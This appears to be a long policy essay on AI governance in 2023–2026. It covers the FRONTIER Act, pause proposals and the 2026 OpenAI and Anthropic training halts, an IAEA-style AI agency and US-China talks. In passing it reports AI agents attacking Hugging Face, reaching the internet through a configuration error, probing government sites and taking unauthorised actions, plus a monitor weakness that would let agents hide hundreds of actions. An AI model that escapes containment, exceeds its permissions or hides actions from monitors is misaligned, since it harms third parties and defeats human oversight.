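Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill incorporated the catastrophic-risk provisions of their June draft. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developers. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit. A developer with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an independent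 verification organisation.

The bill would license these verifiers but not developers. A verifier would have to be independent of the AI industry and submit its methods to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether a developer reduces catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. This standard is permissive if it simply compares expected benefits with expected harms. A model that brought $5 billion in benefits and might cause a $100 billion disaster would pass unless the probability of disaster exceeded 5 per cent. The under secretary could use the rules for verifiers to demand more caution.

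Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier could lose its licence if models it had assessed proved inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer and recommended adequate fixes. But it would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless wilful misconduct killed or seriously injured someone. This immunity might persuade more organisations to become verifiers, but it would also leave the threat of losing a licence as the main reason to do the work well.

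A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce, who could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. After a preliminary determination, the secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and could last 90 days, so the two together could stop a model for 135 days before the secretary had to make a new finding. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. It could then ask for a quick hearing, in which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could appeal to the federal courts in Washington. The penalty for breaking an order could be $10 million a day for each violation.

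The power may be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending." It defines catastrophic risk, much as the states do, as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. A model that posed such a risk today would arguably qualify even if the disaster was years away, though judges might well require a more immediate danger. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary for AI security but could overrule that official, so a political appointee would make the final decision.

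The bill would also narrow executive power by making its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause might have complicated the use of export controls against Anthropic in June, although officials could have cited other grounds. The bill would also close two gaps in the state laws. It would count expert help with a cyber weapon as a route to catastrophe regardless of who directs the attack, and it would require developers to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

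### A licence compared with the new powers

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The bill also calls for outside evaluators, who would register with the department, review developers regularly and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Baker Botts describes the bill as an early, private draft. It builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June, which covers a developer only if it builds very large models and has either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget of more than $1 billion.

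| | Licence proposed in 2023 | Order 14409 | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the government does nothing | The developer must wait | The developer may release | The developer may release | The developer may release |
| Who can stop a model | A licensing body | Nobody, under this order | Secretary of commerce | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
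| Who has to make the case | Developer | Nobody | Secretary | Commerce Department |
| Main source of information | Application, tests and audits | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Verifiers, audits and incident reports | Evaluators, public reports and incident reports |

The most important difference, shown in the first row, is that an overworked agency would delay models under a licence but miss dangers under an emergency power. The emergency power is much easier on developers and better suited to a period when tests often give unclear results. It is weakest against open models, because an order could bind a developer and anyone knowingly working with it but could not recover weights that strangers had already downloaded. The secretary would therefore have to act before the release, based on a warning from a verifier or the company itself.

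Requiring a judge, as Anthropic wanted, would better protect companies from an official who wanted to punish them, and the company's experience in June may help explain its position. Judges can issue temporary orders within days or hours, so the delay need not be long. But judges would still depend on the department for technical evidence, and a dangerous model could stay in use if the department were unwilling to ask for an order.

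### After the November elections

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, signalled that the House would not act before its election recess. Obernolte then hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena. On 2 December, Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation.

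The Democrats' victory led to a rewrite of the bill. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of the new version, which would leave stricter state laws in place. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that she had not released the full text. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Any bill that does not pass by 3 January will expire with the old Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

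Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes but need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most Senate legislation requires. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. In September, Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax, so he could well veto any bill that the companies or his advisers strongly oppose.

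Some members of the new Congress want to go further than the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a planned bill from Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, that would prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards were in place, and punish company employees who deployed unauthorised systems. The bill could amount to licensing for one class of models, depending on who gives the authorisation. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would halt advanced AI development until a new agency existed. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's bills, won a House seat and proposes independently verified safety standards with fines for breaking them.

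## Proposals to pause AI development

No laboratory stopped training because of the March 2023 pause letter. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter, credited it with making it acceptable to discuss slowing AI down. That effect is hard to measure, but the idea of slowing AI down persisted. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each halted some of their training, and members of Congress had introduced a bill to halt much more training.

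### The debate of autumn 2023

In September 2023, about when the letter's six months would have ended, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate on pausing AI. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but according to *Pause For Thought*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, none would argue for the six-month pause, although many had signed the letter. Most thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, so the pause might not have stopped anything.

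Proposals differed on when a pause should begin and how long it should last. Some people wanted to save a pause until just before AI became dangerous. David Manheim wanted a halt that would last until governments had an agency to examine new frontier models, much as the Food and Drug Administration examines medicines. Rob Bensinger defended stopping altogether, which appeals to people who expect advanced systems to deceive any regulator. Nora Belrose opposed all three proposals.

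Proposals for a pause partly agreed on enforcement. Governments would ban models trained with more compute than GPT-4, monitor high-performance chips to catch domestic violators, and refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out. Belrose replied that developers would rent computers in those countries, or build models that were technically below the limit but used their parameters more efficiently. A short ban could probably survive some cheating, since few companies in 2023 had enough chips to train a model above the limit. A long ban would be much harder to enforce, because better algorithms and cheaper chips keep reducing the hardware a violator would have to hide. *Pause For Thought* tested drastic limits on computing in a forecasting tool and could delay very advanced AI only from 2040 to 2070.

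Opponents also warned of a "compute overhang". Chips would keep improving during a pause, and when it ended companies would use all the stored-up computing power at once. AI would then advance in one large jump, leaving less chance to find and fix problems in intermediate models. The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. Heim and Koessler estimated that training compute grows about fourfold a year. If companies kept adding computing power at that pace, the largest possible run would grow by:

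- after six months: 4^0.5 = 2 times
- after three years: 4^3 = 64 times

A doubling of compute is fairly small, but a 64-fold increase is roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The objection is therefore weak against the six-month pause in the letter but serious against a pause of several years. Even then, the jump may be smaller than this, because companies would have less reason to buy chips they could not use for training.

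Rivals abroad were a bigger problem for a six-month pause. Supporters of a late pause accepted that a country should not pause for longer than its lead. If China were two years behind, for example, the West could pause for slightly less than two years. By 2026, leading Chinese open models were only four to seven months behind in cyber abilities, so a six-month American pause could have used up that lead unless China paused too.

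Supporters of a pause mainly argued that it would give researchers time to learn how to control AI. Belrose doubted that researchers would use the time well without advanced models to study, and said that theoretical work before such models existed had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan objected that some of that early work had been right. Belrose's argument counts against pausing too early, but less against a late pause, when researchers would have much better models. However, nobody may recognise the right moment for a late pause.

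Matthew Barnett worried that a pause might never end, noting that the moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests had become permanent. Manheim concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values, because opponents of a pause mostly expected AI to be controllable. If he was right, evidence about how models behave should have changed some people's views.

### Conditional pauses, protests and the 2025 statement

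Pausing later suited AI companies because they could keep developing AI in the meantime and choose when to stop. OpenAI had already promised something similar, and its framework still includes a halt under certain conditions. Anthropic made a similar pledge in 2023 but dropped it in February 2026.

Campaigners tried to win over the public. Holly Elmore argued in the 2023 debate that people in most Western countries already disliked AI, and that safety advocates relied too heavily on privately persuading companies and officials. She began leading protests at Meta's San Francisco office that autumn.

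In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered the statement, compared with about 31,000 for the institute's 2023 letter.

The demand for a ban on superintelligence avoided two weaknesses of the original letter. It had no fixed end date, so it avoided the objection that everyone would be back where they started after six months, and it left ordinary AI products alone. But such a ban is harder to apply than a compute threshold, because somebody has to predict what a training run will produce. With a threshold, a company knows in advance which runs are forbidden.

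### What OpenAI and Anthropic halted in 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It resumed this work in a more limited form fairly quickly. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers, so some of the slowdown will outlast the halt. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued.

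On 7 August OpenAI also slowed work on Astra because of its possible Critical rating. A White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August many Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure systems. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August and was still delaying some small experimental runs on 1 September.

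After disclosing three incidents in July, Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own cyber evaluations. It also stopped training for several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model practises tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitoring tool. Anthropic also allowed outside evaluations to resume, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

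Outsiders learned about most of this late. In mid-August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) then contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI, which had admitted to a pause. Anthropic had probably halted some of its own training by then, but it did not announce this for another two weeks.

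OpenAI halted training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to Friday 25 September, hours after the company disclosed other incidents involving federal websites. OpenAI promised to resume only when confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to have to "hit pause" again.

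OpenAI ended that halt by resuming training on 1 October but disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's count of 11 days, which would put the start of the halt at 20 September, five days before the reported decision.

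| Halt | What stopped | How long | Who decided | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | OpenAI | None announced |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI | None announced |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Many Astra workloads | Until each met new security rules | OpenAI | White House informed, but no inspection announced |
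| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Anthropic | None announced |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, by its own count | OpenAI | Fixes to monitoring not verified |

The last entry refers to a review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety. In a pilot earlier in 2026, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes by 22 October.

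The September halt offers some evidence on whether extra time helps. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming training. Eleven days were enough for useful work because the company had a specific problem and capable models to test its defences with, much as Belrose's argument would suggest. Learning whether a model has dangerous aims of its own could take far longer.

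### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

On 28 July 2026, while OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face attack, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 initial signatures, including those of chief executives and chief scientists. The programmer Simon Willison later put the total at 1,324 and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories.

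The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They were particularly worried about AI systems that speed up the development of their successors. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asked for preparations and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

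Companies preferred to talk about a shared mechanism for pausing because they faced the prisoner's dilemma named in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that stops while its rivals continue loses ground and the danger remains, but if its rivals stop, it gains by continuing. Every company may therefore continue even if all would prefer a general halt.

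The halts of that summer suggest that the dilemma is less severe for short pauses. A company loses little of its lead in two weeks, and continuing has drawbacks too. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more of its researchers without a pause. He also said that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment internally. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a halt of many months is hard to imagine without an agreement or a law.

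Amodei went further in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and then global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what others did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. The evaluators were the most useful of the three steps for verifying a halt, because they could see from inside a company which training runs had stopped. Later in the year Anthropic still described its aim as a "coordinated, verifiable approach", but no agreement yet bound the companies to a common pace.

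### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders rejected the language of pacing when he introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. He said that a driver racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes", according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day.

The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses people in most fields of thought or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Standard reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a model above 10^25 operations, or release one that was not already public, until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. After that, developers of such models would need the department's authorisation.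 People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The bill is close to the halt that Manheim proposed in 2023, with a permanent ban added. It is stricter than the pause letter, which would have allowed models up to the level of GPT-4, roughly twice the bill's threshold. Taken literally, the bill's ban on modifying models would also stop developers from retraining a model to make it safer.

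The condition for ending the halt could cause more trouble than the threshold. Both the EU AI Office and the American testing centre had gone months with senior posts unfilled. A president who wanted a longer halt could leave posts in the new department empty, and one who disliked the law could fill them quickly and approve weak rules to end the halt. Because nobody would have to vote to extend the pause, Barnett's fear that it would never end is more plausible.

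Both versions were still in committee in late 2026. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the original sponsors, wanted a pause to top her party's agenda on the first day of the new Congress. Trump had said in September that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes".

### Whether 2026 vindicated the letter

The 2023 letter called for a public, verifiable halt of at least six months by all the main developers. No halt by OpenAI or Anthropic came close to this. OpenAI's two general halts to reinforcement learning lasted a total of 25 days. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart, and its competitors were free to continue.

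These halts were much more like the late pause that some participants preferred in 2023. Companies stopped when they had evidence of a particular danger, used advanced models to study it, and resumed when they thought they had dealt with it. Axios reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean giving laboratories enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, and that she saw OpenAI's August pause as a good sign. Her approach requires someone to enforce those standards when a company does not want to wait.

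The letter was right that developers might lose control of their systems, but probably wrong about when to stop. The incidents that led to the halts involved models far more capable than GPT-4, and a six-month pause in 2023 would have ended almost three years before those incidents. The pause might still have been valuable if governments had used it to develop tools for verifying a later halt. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies were still asking for those tools.

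## An international agency for AI

Verifying a halt in several countries would require inspectors whom all the governments trusted. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders, and then the UN Secretary-General, suggested an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments never began negotiating one. By December 2026 the UN had a scientific panel and a recurring conference on AI instead, and the United States and China had started their own dialogue.

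### The proposals of May and June 2023

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, proposed an international agency for AI on 22 May 2023 in *Governance of superintelligence* (OpenAI, 2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest companies. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* quotes their plan for the agency to inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they could deploy a model. It would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute.

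The founders said only that the world would "likely" need such an agency "eventually". The Decoder reported that they also thought stopping superintelligence altogether would take a "global surveillance regime" that might still fail. An agency that had to find every large training run would need some of the same surveillance, although watching the biggest data centres is easier than watching every developer.

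António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, backed the idea of an international AI agency on 12 June, according to Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023). Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023) reports that he favoured an agency "inspired by" the IAEA and promised a high-level advisory body to prepare initiatives. He could appoint advisers himself, but only member states could create an agency. On 18 July, Britain convened the Security Council's first meeting on AI as a threat to international peace, according to UN News' *Guterres calls for AI ‘that bridges divides’, rather than pushing us apart* (2023).

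### What inspectors would need

Nuclear inspection is largely bookkeeping. For each site and period, inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors compare the result with a "significant quantity", roughly enough to make a bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. They can weigh the material, seal its containers and leave cameras behind.

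AI chips are the nearest equivalent. Few companies can make the advanced ones, and the data centres that hold them in large numbers are hard to hide, so an inspector could count them fairly reliably. But the count would not reveal what the chips were doing, because the same hardware can train a model or answer customers' questions. An agency would have to account for computing time as well:

unaccounted compute = chips × operations per chip per week × weeks − declared work

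A site with 100,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each performing 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week at its rated speed, could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 13 weeks. If the operator's records left 5 per cent of that unaccounted for, the gap would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, enough for a training run above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Inspectors would also have to visit often, because a developer with a very large cluster could start and finish such a run between two monthly inspections.

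The finished model is even harder to track than the computing. At two bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying a model also leaves the original intact, so nothing goes missing as it would if someone stole plutonium.

Inspectors also need a right of entry. The IAEA gets this from agreements with individual states, many of which have accepted an additional protocol that allows visits at short notice to places they have not declared. No international body has such a right over AI. The European Commission comes closest, but it can demand access only to models that fall under the EU's AI Act, so it could not inspect an American or Chinese military project.

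States need a reason to accept inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Advanced chips would be an obvious reward in an AI treaty, but the United States restricts their sale to China, and China may want them less than it used to. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Nvidia's H200 was the best processor Chinese buyers could get under approved export licences in late 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said few orders were coming in because China was trying to build its own chip industry.

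Enforcement would be harder still. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions, but both the United States and China have a veto there. Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN, pointed out in an interview carried by allAfrica that nearly all frontier developers are in these two countries. An agency on the IAEA's model would therefore depend for enforcement on the two governments whose companies it most needed to inspect. The United States can use export controls to punish a country that breaks the rules, but it alone decides when to do so.

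Governments therefore have a partial answer to the problem of counting, but no shared right of entry, bargain or means of enforcement.

### What the United Nations created

Guterres appointed the advisory body in October 2023. Its final report, "Governing AI for Humanity", came out in September 2024 and did not recommend an agency. The advisers thought states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. For the time being, they proposed lighter arrangements, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a fund to help poorer countries and a small AI office within the UN.

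The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025 through a resolution of all the member states, which gives them a firmer basis than a summit communiqué. Both resulted fairly directly from the 2023 surge, because Guterres had promised the advisory body at the same press conference where he endorsed an agency. American support did not last. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

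The UN selected the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. Yoshua Bengio leads it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven subjects, which range from the science of AI and its economic effects to security, human rights and child safety. The panel warned that by the time governments have clear evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act. Bengio added that science could not rule out catastrophic harm from more capable AI. The panel's mandate lets it inform governments but not tell them what to do.

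The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) describes six months of preparation that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July. Tammsaar, one of the co-chairs, hoped that Geneva would be AI's "San Francisco moment", referring to the 1945 conference that founded the UN. The meeting founded nothing comparable. It was set up for discussion, and the co-chairs summarise what participants say rather than asking them to adopt binding rules.

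The governments' preference for capacity-building suggests that offering it might attract most countries to an agency. It would do little to attract the two that matter most for inspections, because they already have the chips and the expertise. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026), Bradley McNeil criticizes the UN's approach to capacity-building, arguing that it treats the spread of AI as inevitable and relies on private investment to bring AI to poorer countries. He thinks this could deepen those countries' dependence on the companies whose power worries the panel.

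Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, is more hopeful. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), she compares current AI policy to regulating roads without agreed speed limits or crash tests. She proposes linking the panel to the network of government testing institutes so they can settle what to measure. An inspection agency would need such measurements, so the work could be useful even to people who find the panel and the dialogue too weak.

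### From Bletchley to Geneva

The summit series ran alongside the UN process, and its hosts gradually widened the subject, from a "safety" summit at Bletchley to an "action" summit in Paris and an "impact" summit in New Delhi.

| Summit | Main results | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration on frontier AI, support for government testing, an international scientific report | The EU's AI Act repeats a phrase from the declaration; the scientific report became a series |
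| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety commitments from 16 companies, agreement to connect safety institutes, ministers' promise to work on shared thresholds for severe risks | Several companies published policies and the institutes formed a network, but governments have not agreed on thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign | Little that bears on catastrophic risk |
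| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration with more than 80 backers, including the United States and China; company promises on usage data and testing in more languages | Little visible by late 2026 |

The unfinished work on thresholds is the most important gap for anyone who wants an agency. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union promised to work out when a model's risks are severe enough to require action. An agency would need such a rule to know which models to inspect. The companies then set their own thresholds, which each can change. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

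The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley has outlasted most of the summits' political promises. Bengio's team published an interim version before the Seoul summit, a full International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and a second edition, which the United States did not back, in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed, and a panel nominated by some 30 governments, the EU and the UN advised them. The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them, but it does not recommend policies. The experts whom Governor Newsom consulted after vetoing SB 1047 drew on it, so it influenced Californian law at least indirectly.

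The 2025 report had already described the dilemma over evidence that the UN panel stressed eighteen months later, so some duplication is likely, particularly since Bengio leads both projects. But the panel covers many more subjects and answers to every UN member, which could make its findings harder for governments outside the summit series to dismiss.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

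American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, with little visible result. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that little further cooperation followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. Bessent said the two countries particularly wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

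The first exchange took place in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese. Trump and Xi then announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reproduces both governments' texts, which are almost the same, though the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

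Even an incident channel, which is far more modest than an inspectorate, needs rules. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out an agenda for the next round of China-US talks on AI. The two sides would define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail. The post also called for consequences if a government failed to report.

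Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. A government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. The United States has no general federal law requiring such reports. A company may also be slow to notice an incident, as California alleges OpenAI was with the attack on Hugging Face. If the target had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have found out before Washington.

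Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions, but TechRadar notes that neither government explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the two sides had yet to settle the details of the incident channel. They scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). No results from that round appear to have been published by early December.

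### Why no agency followed

Rivalry between the United States and China explains most of the failure. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, said the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. Each government therefore has reason to fear that inspectors would slow its companies or reveal their methods to the other side. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI and said the United States would not allow it. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. China risks little by taking that position while Washington opposes global rules, and the position is not an offer to admit inspectors.

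Rivalry is not a complete explanation, since the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the IAEA during the Cold War. But both already had nuclear weapons, and inspections fell mostly on countries without them. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading countries themselves, which they would find much less attractive.

The difficulty of verification probably mattered less in 2023 than it would in a real negotiation, because governments never got as far as trying to draft an inspection treaty. Still, the lack of reliable methods gave sceptics an easy objection, and it would become the main obstacle if the two governments decided they wanted a deal. Research on verification is therefore worth funding before they do.

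The argument that an agency needs a disaster first is harder to judge. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made the danger more concrete and probably helped the case for an incident channel, but Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue two months earlier. The attack also apparently injured nobody, so it is a poor test of how governments would react to mass casualties. Such a disaster might push them towards inspections, but it could also make them less willing to cooperate, especially if one government mistook an accident in the other's laboratory for a deliberate attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the channel would have to deal with both accidents and deliberate attacks, and in the first hours officials may not know which they are facing.

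## How much would have happened without the surge

Rivalry between the United States and China would have made an international inspectorate unlikely in any year. The surge's effect on the institutes, laws and promises that did come about is harder to judge, because many officials were working on AI policy before March 2023. The British institute probably would not exist without that year's alarm, but several other policies would look much the same without any open letter.

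### How to attribute a policy to an event

No one can observe 2023 without the surge, so the evidence about what the surge caused has to be indirect. Dates can rule out some causes, but they are misleading when a policy's purpose changes under the same name, as happened with the British taskforce.

Documents and testimony can link a decision to a cause. A statement from the day of a meeting is usually better evidence than participants' memories two years later, although official statements leave a lot out. Participants also tend to give credit to themselves and their allies. Comparing countries helps correct for this bias. Most governments had to deal with ChatGPT in 2023, but the people warning of catastrophe had much easier access to ministers in London than in most capitals. If the warnings mattered, Britain should have done more about catastrophic risk than countries that had the same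 chatbots. But governments copy one another, so ten national institutes are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

Any rival cause has to pass the same tests. The contributions of different causes need not add up to 100 per cent. If a policy needed both public alarm and a sympathetic prime minister, it would have failed if either had been missing, so it depended heavily on both.

The answer also varies with the date chosen for the comparison, because the surge may only have brought forward something that was coming anyway. The end of March 2026 is a useful cut-off because in April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose cyber abilities would have alarmed governments whatever had happened in 2023. A result's dependence on the surge is high if probably nothing similar would have existed by the cut-off without it, partial if something similar would have existed but later or with less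 attention to catastrophic risk, and low if the result would have been much the same.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the warnings

Within about six months, ChatGPT became popular, GPT-4 showed how fast the underlying models were improving, and researchers publicly warned of catastrophe. People often credit all the AI policy of 2023 to ChatGPT alone. ChatGPT and GPT-4 helped cause the surge in attention to catastrophic risk, but they could also affect policy without that surge.

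ChatGPT's popularity tended to produce policies about more ordinary problems, which Italy and China could address without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe. Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot for about a month from the end of March 2023 over concerns about privacy and the protection of children. China published draft rules for generative AI in April and brought the final version into force in August, mainly to control what these services tell the public.

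GPT-4's capability is much harder to separate from the warnings. The pause letter used the model as its benchmark, and progress in recent systems had changed Hinton's mind about how soon machines might surpass people. Without public warnings, researchers and companies could still have shown officials an alarming model in private, and some government testing might have followed. The warnings probably mattered most because they made the subject urgent for heads of government, who have little time for technical briefings.

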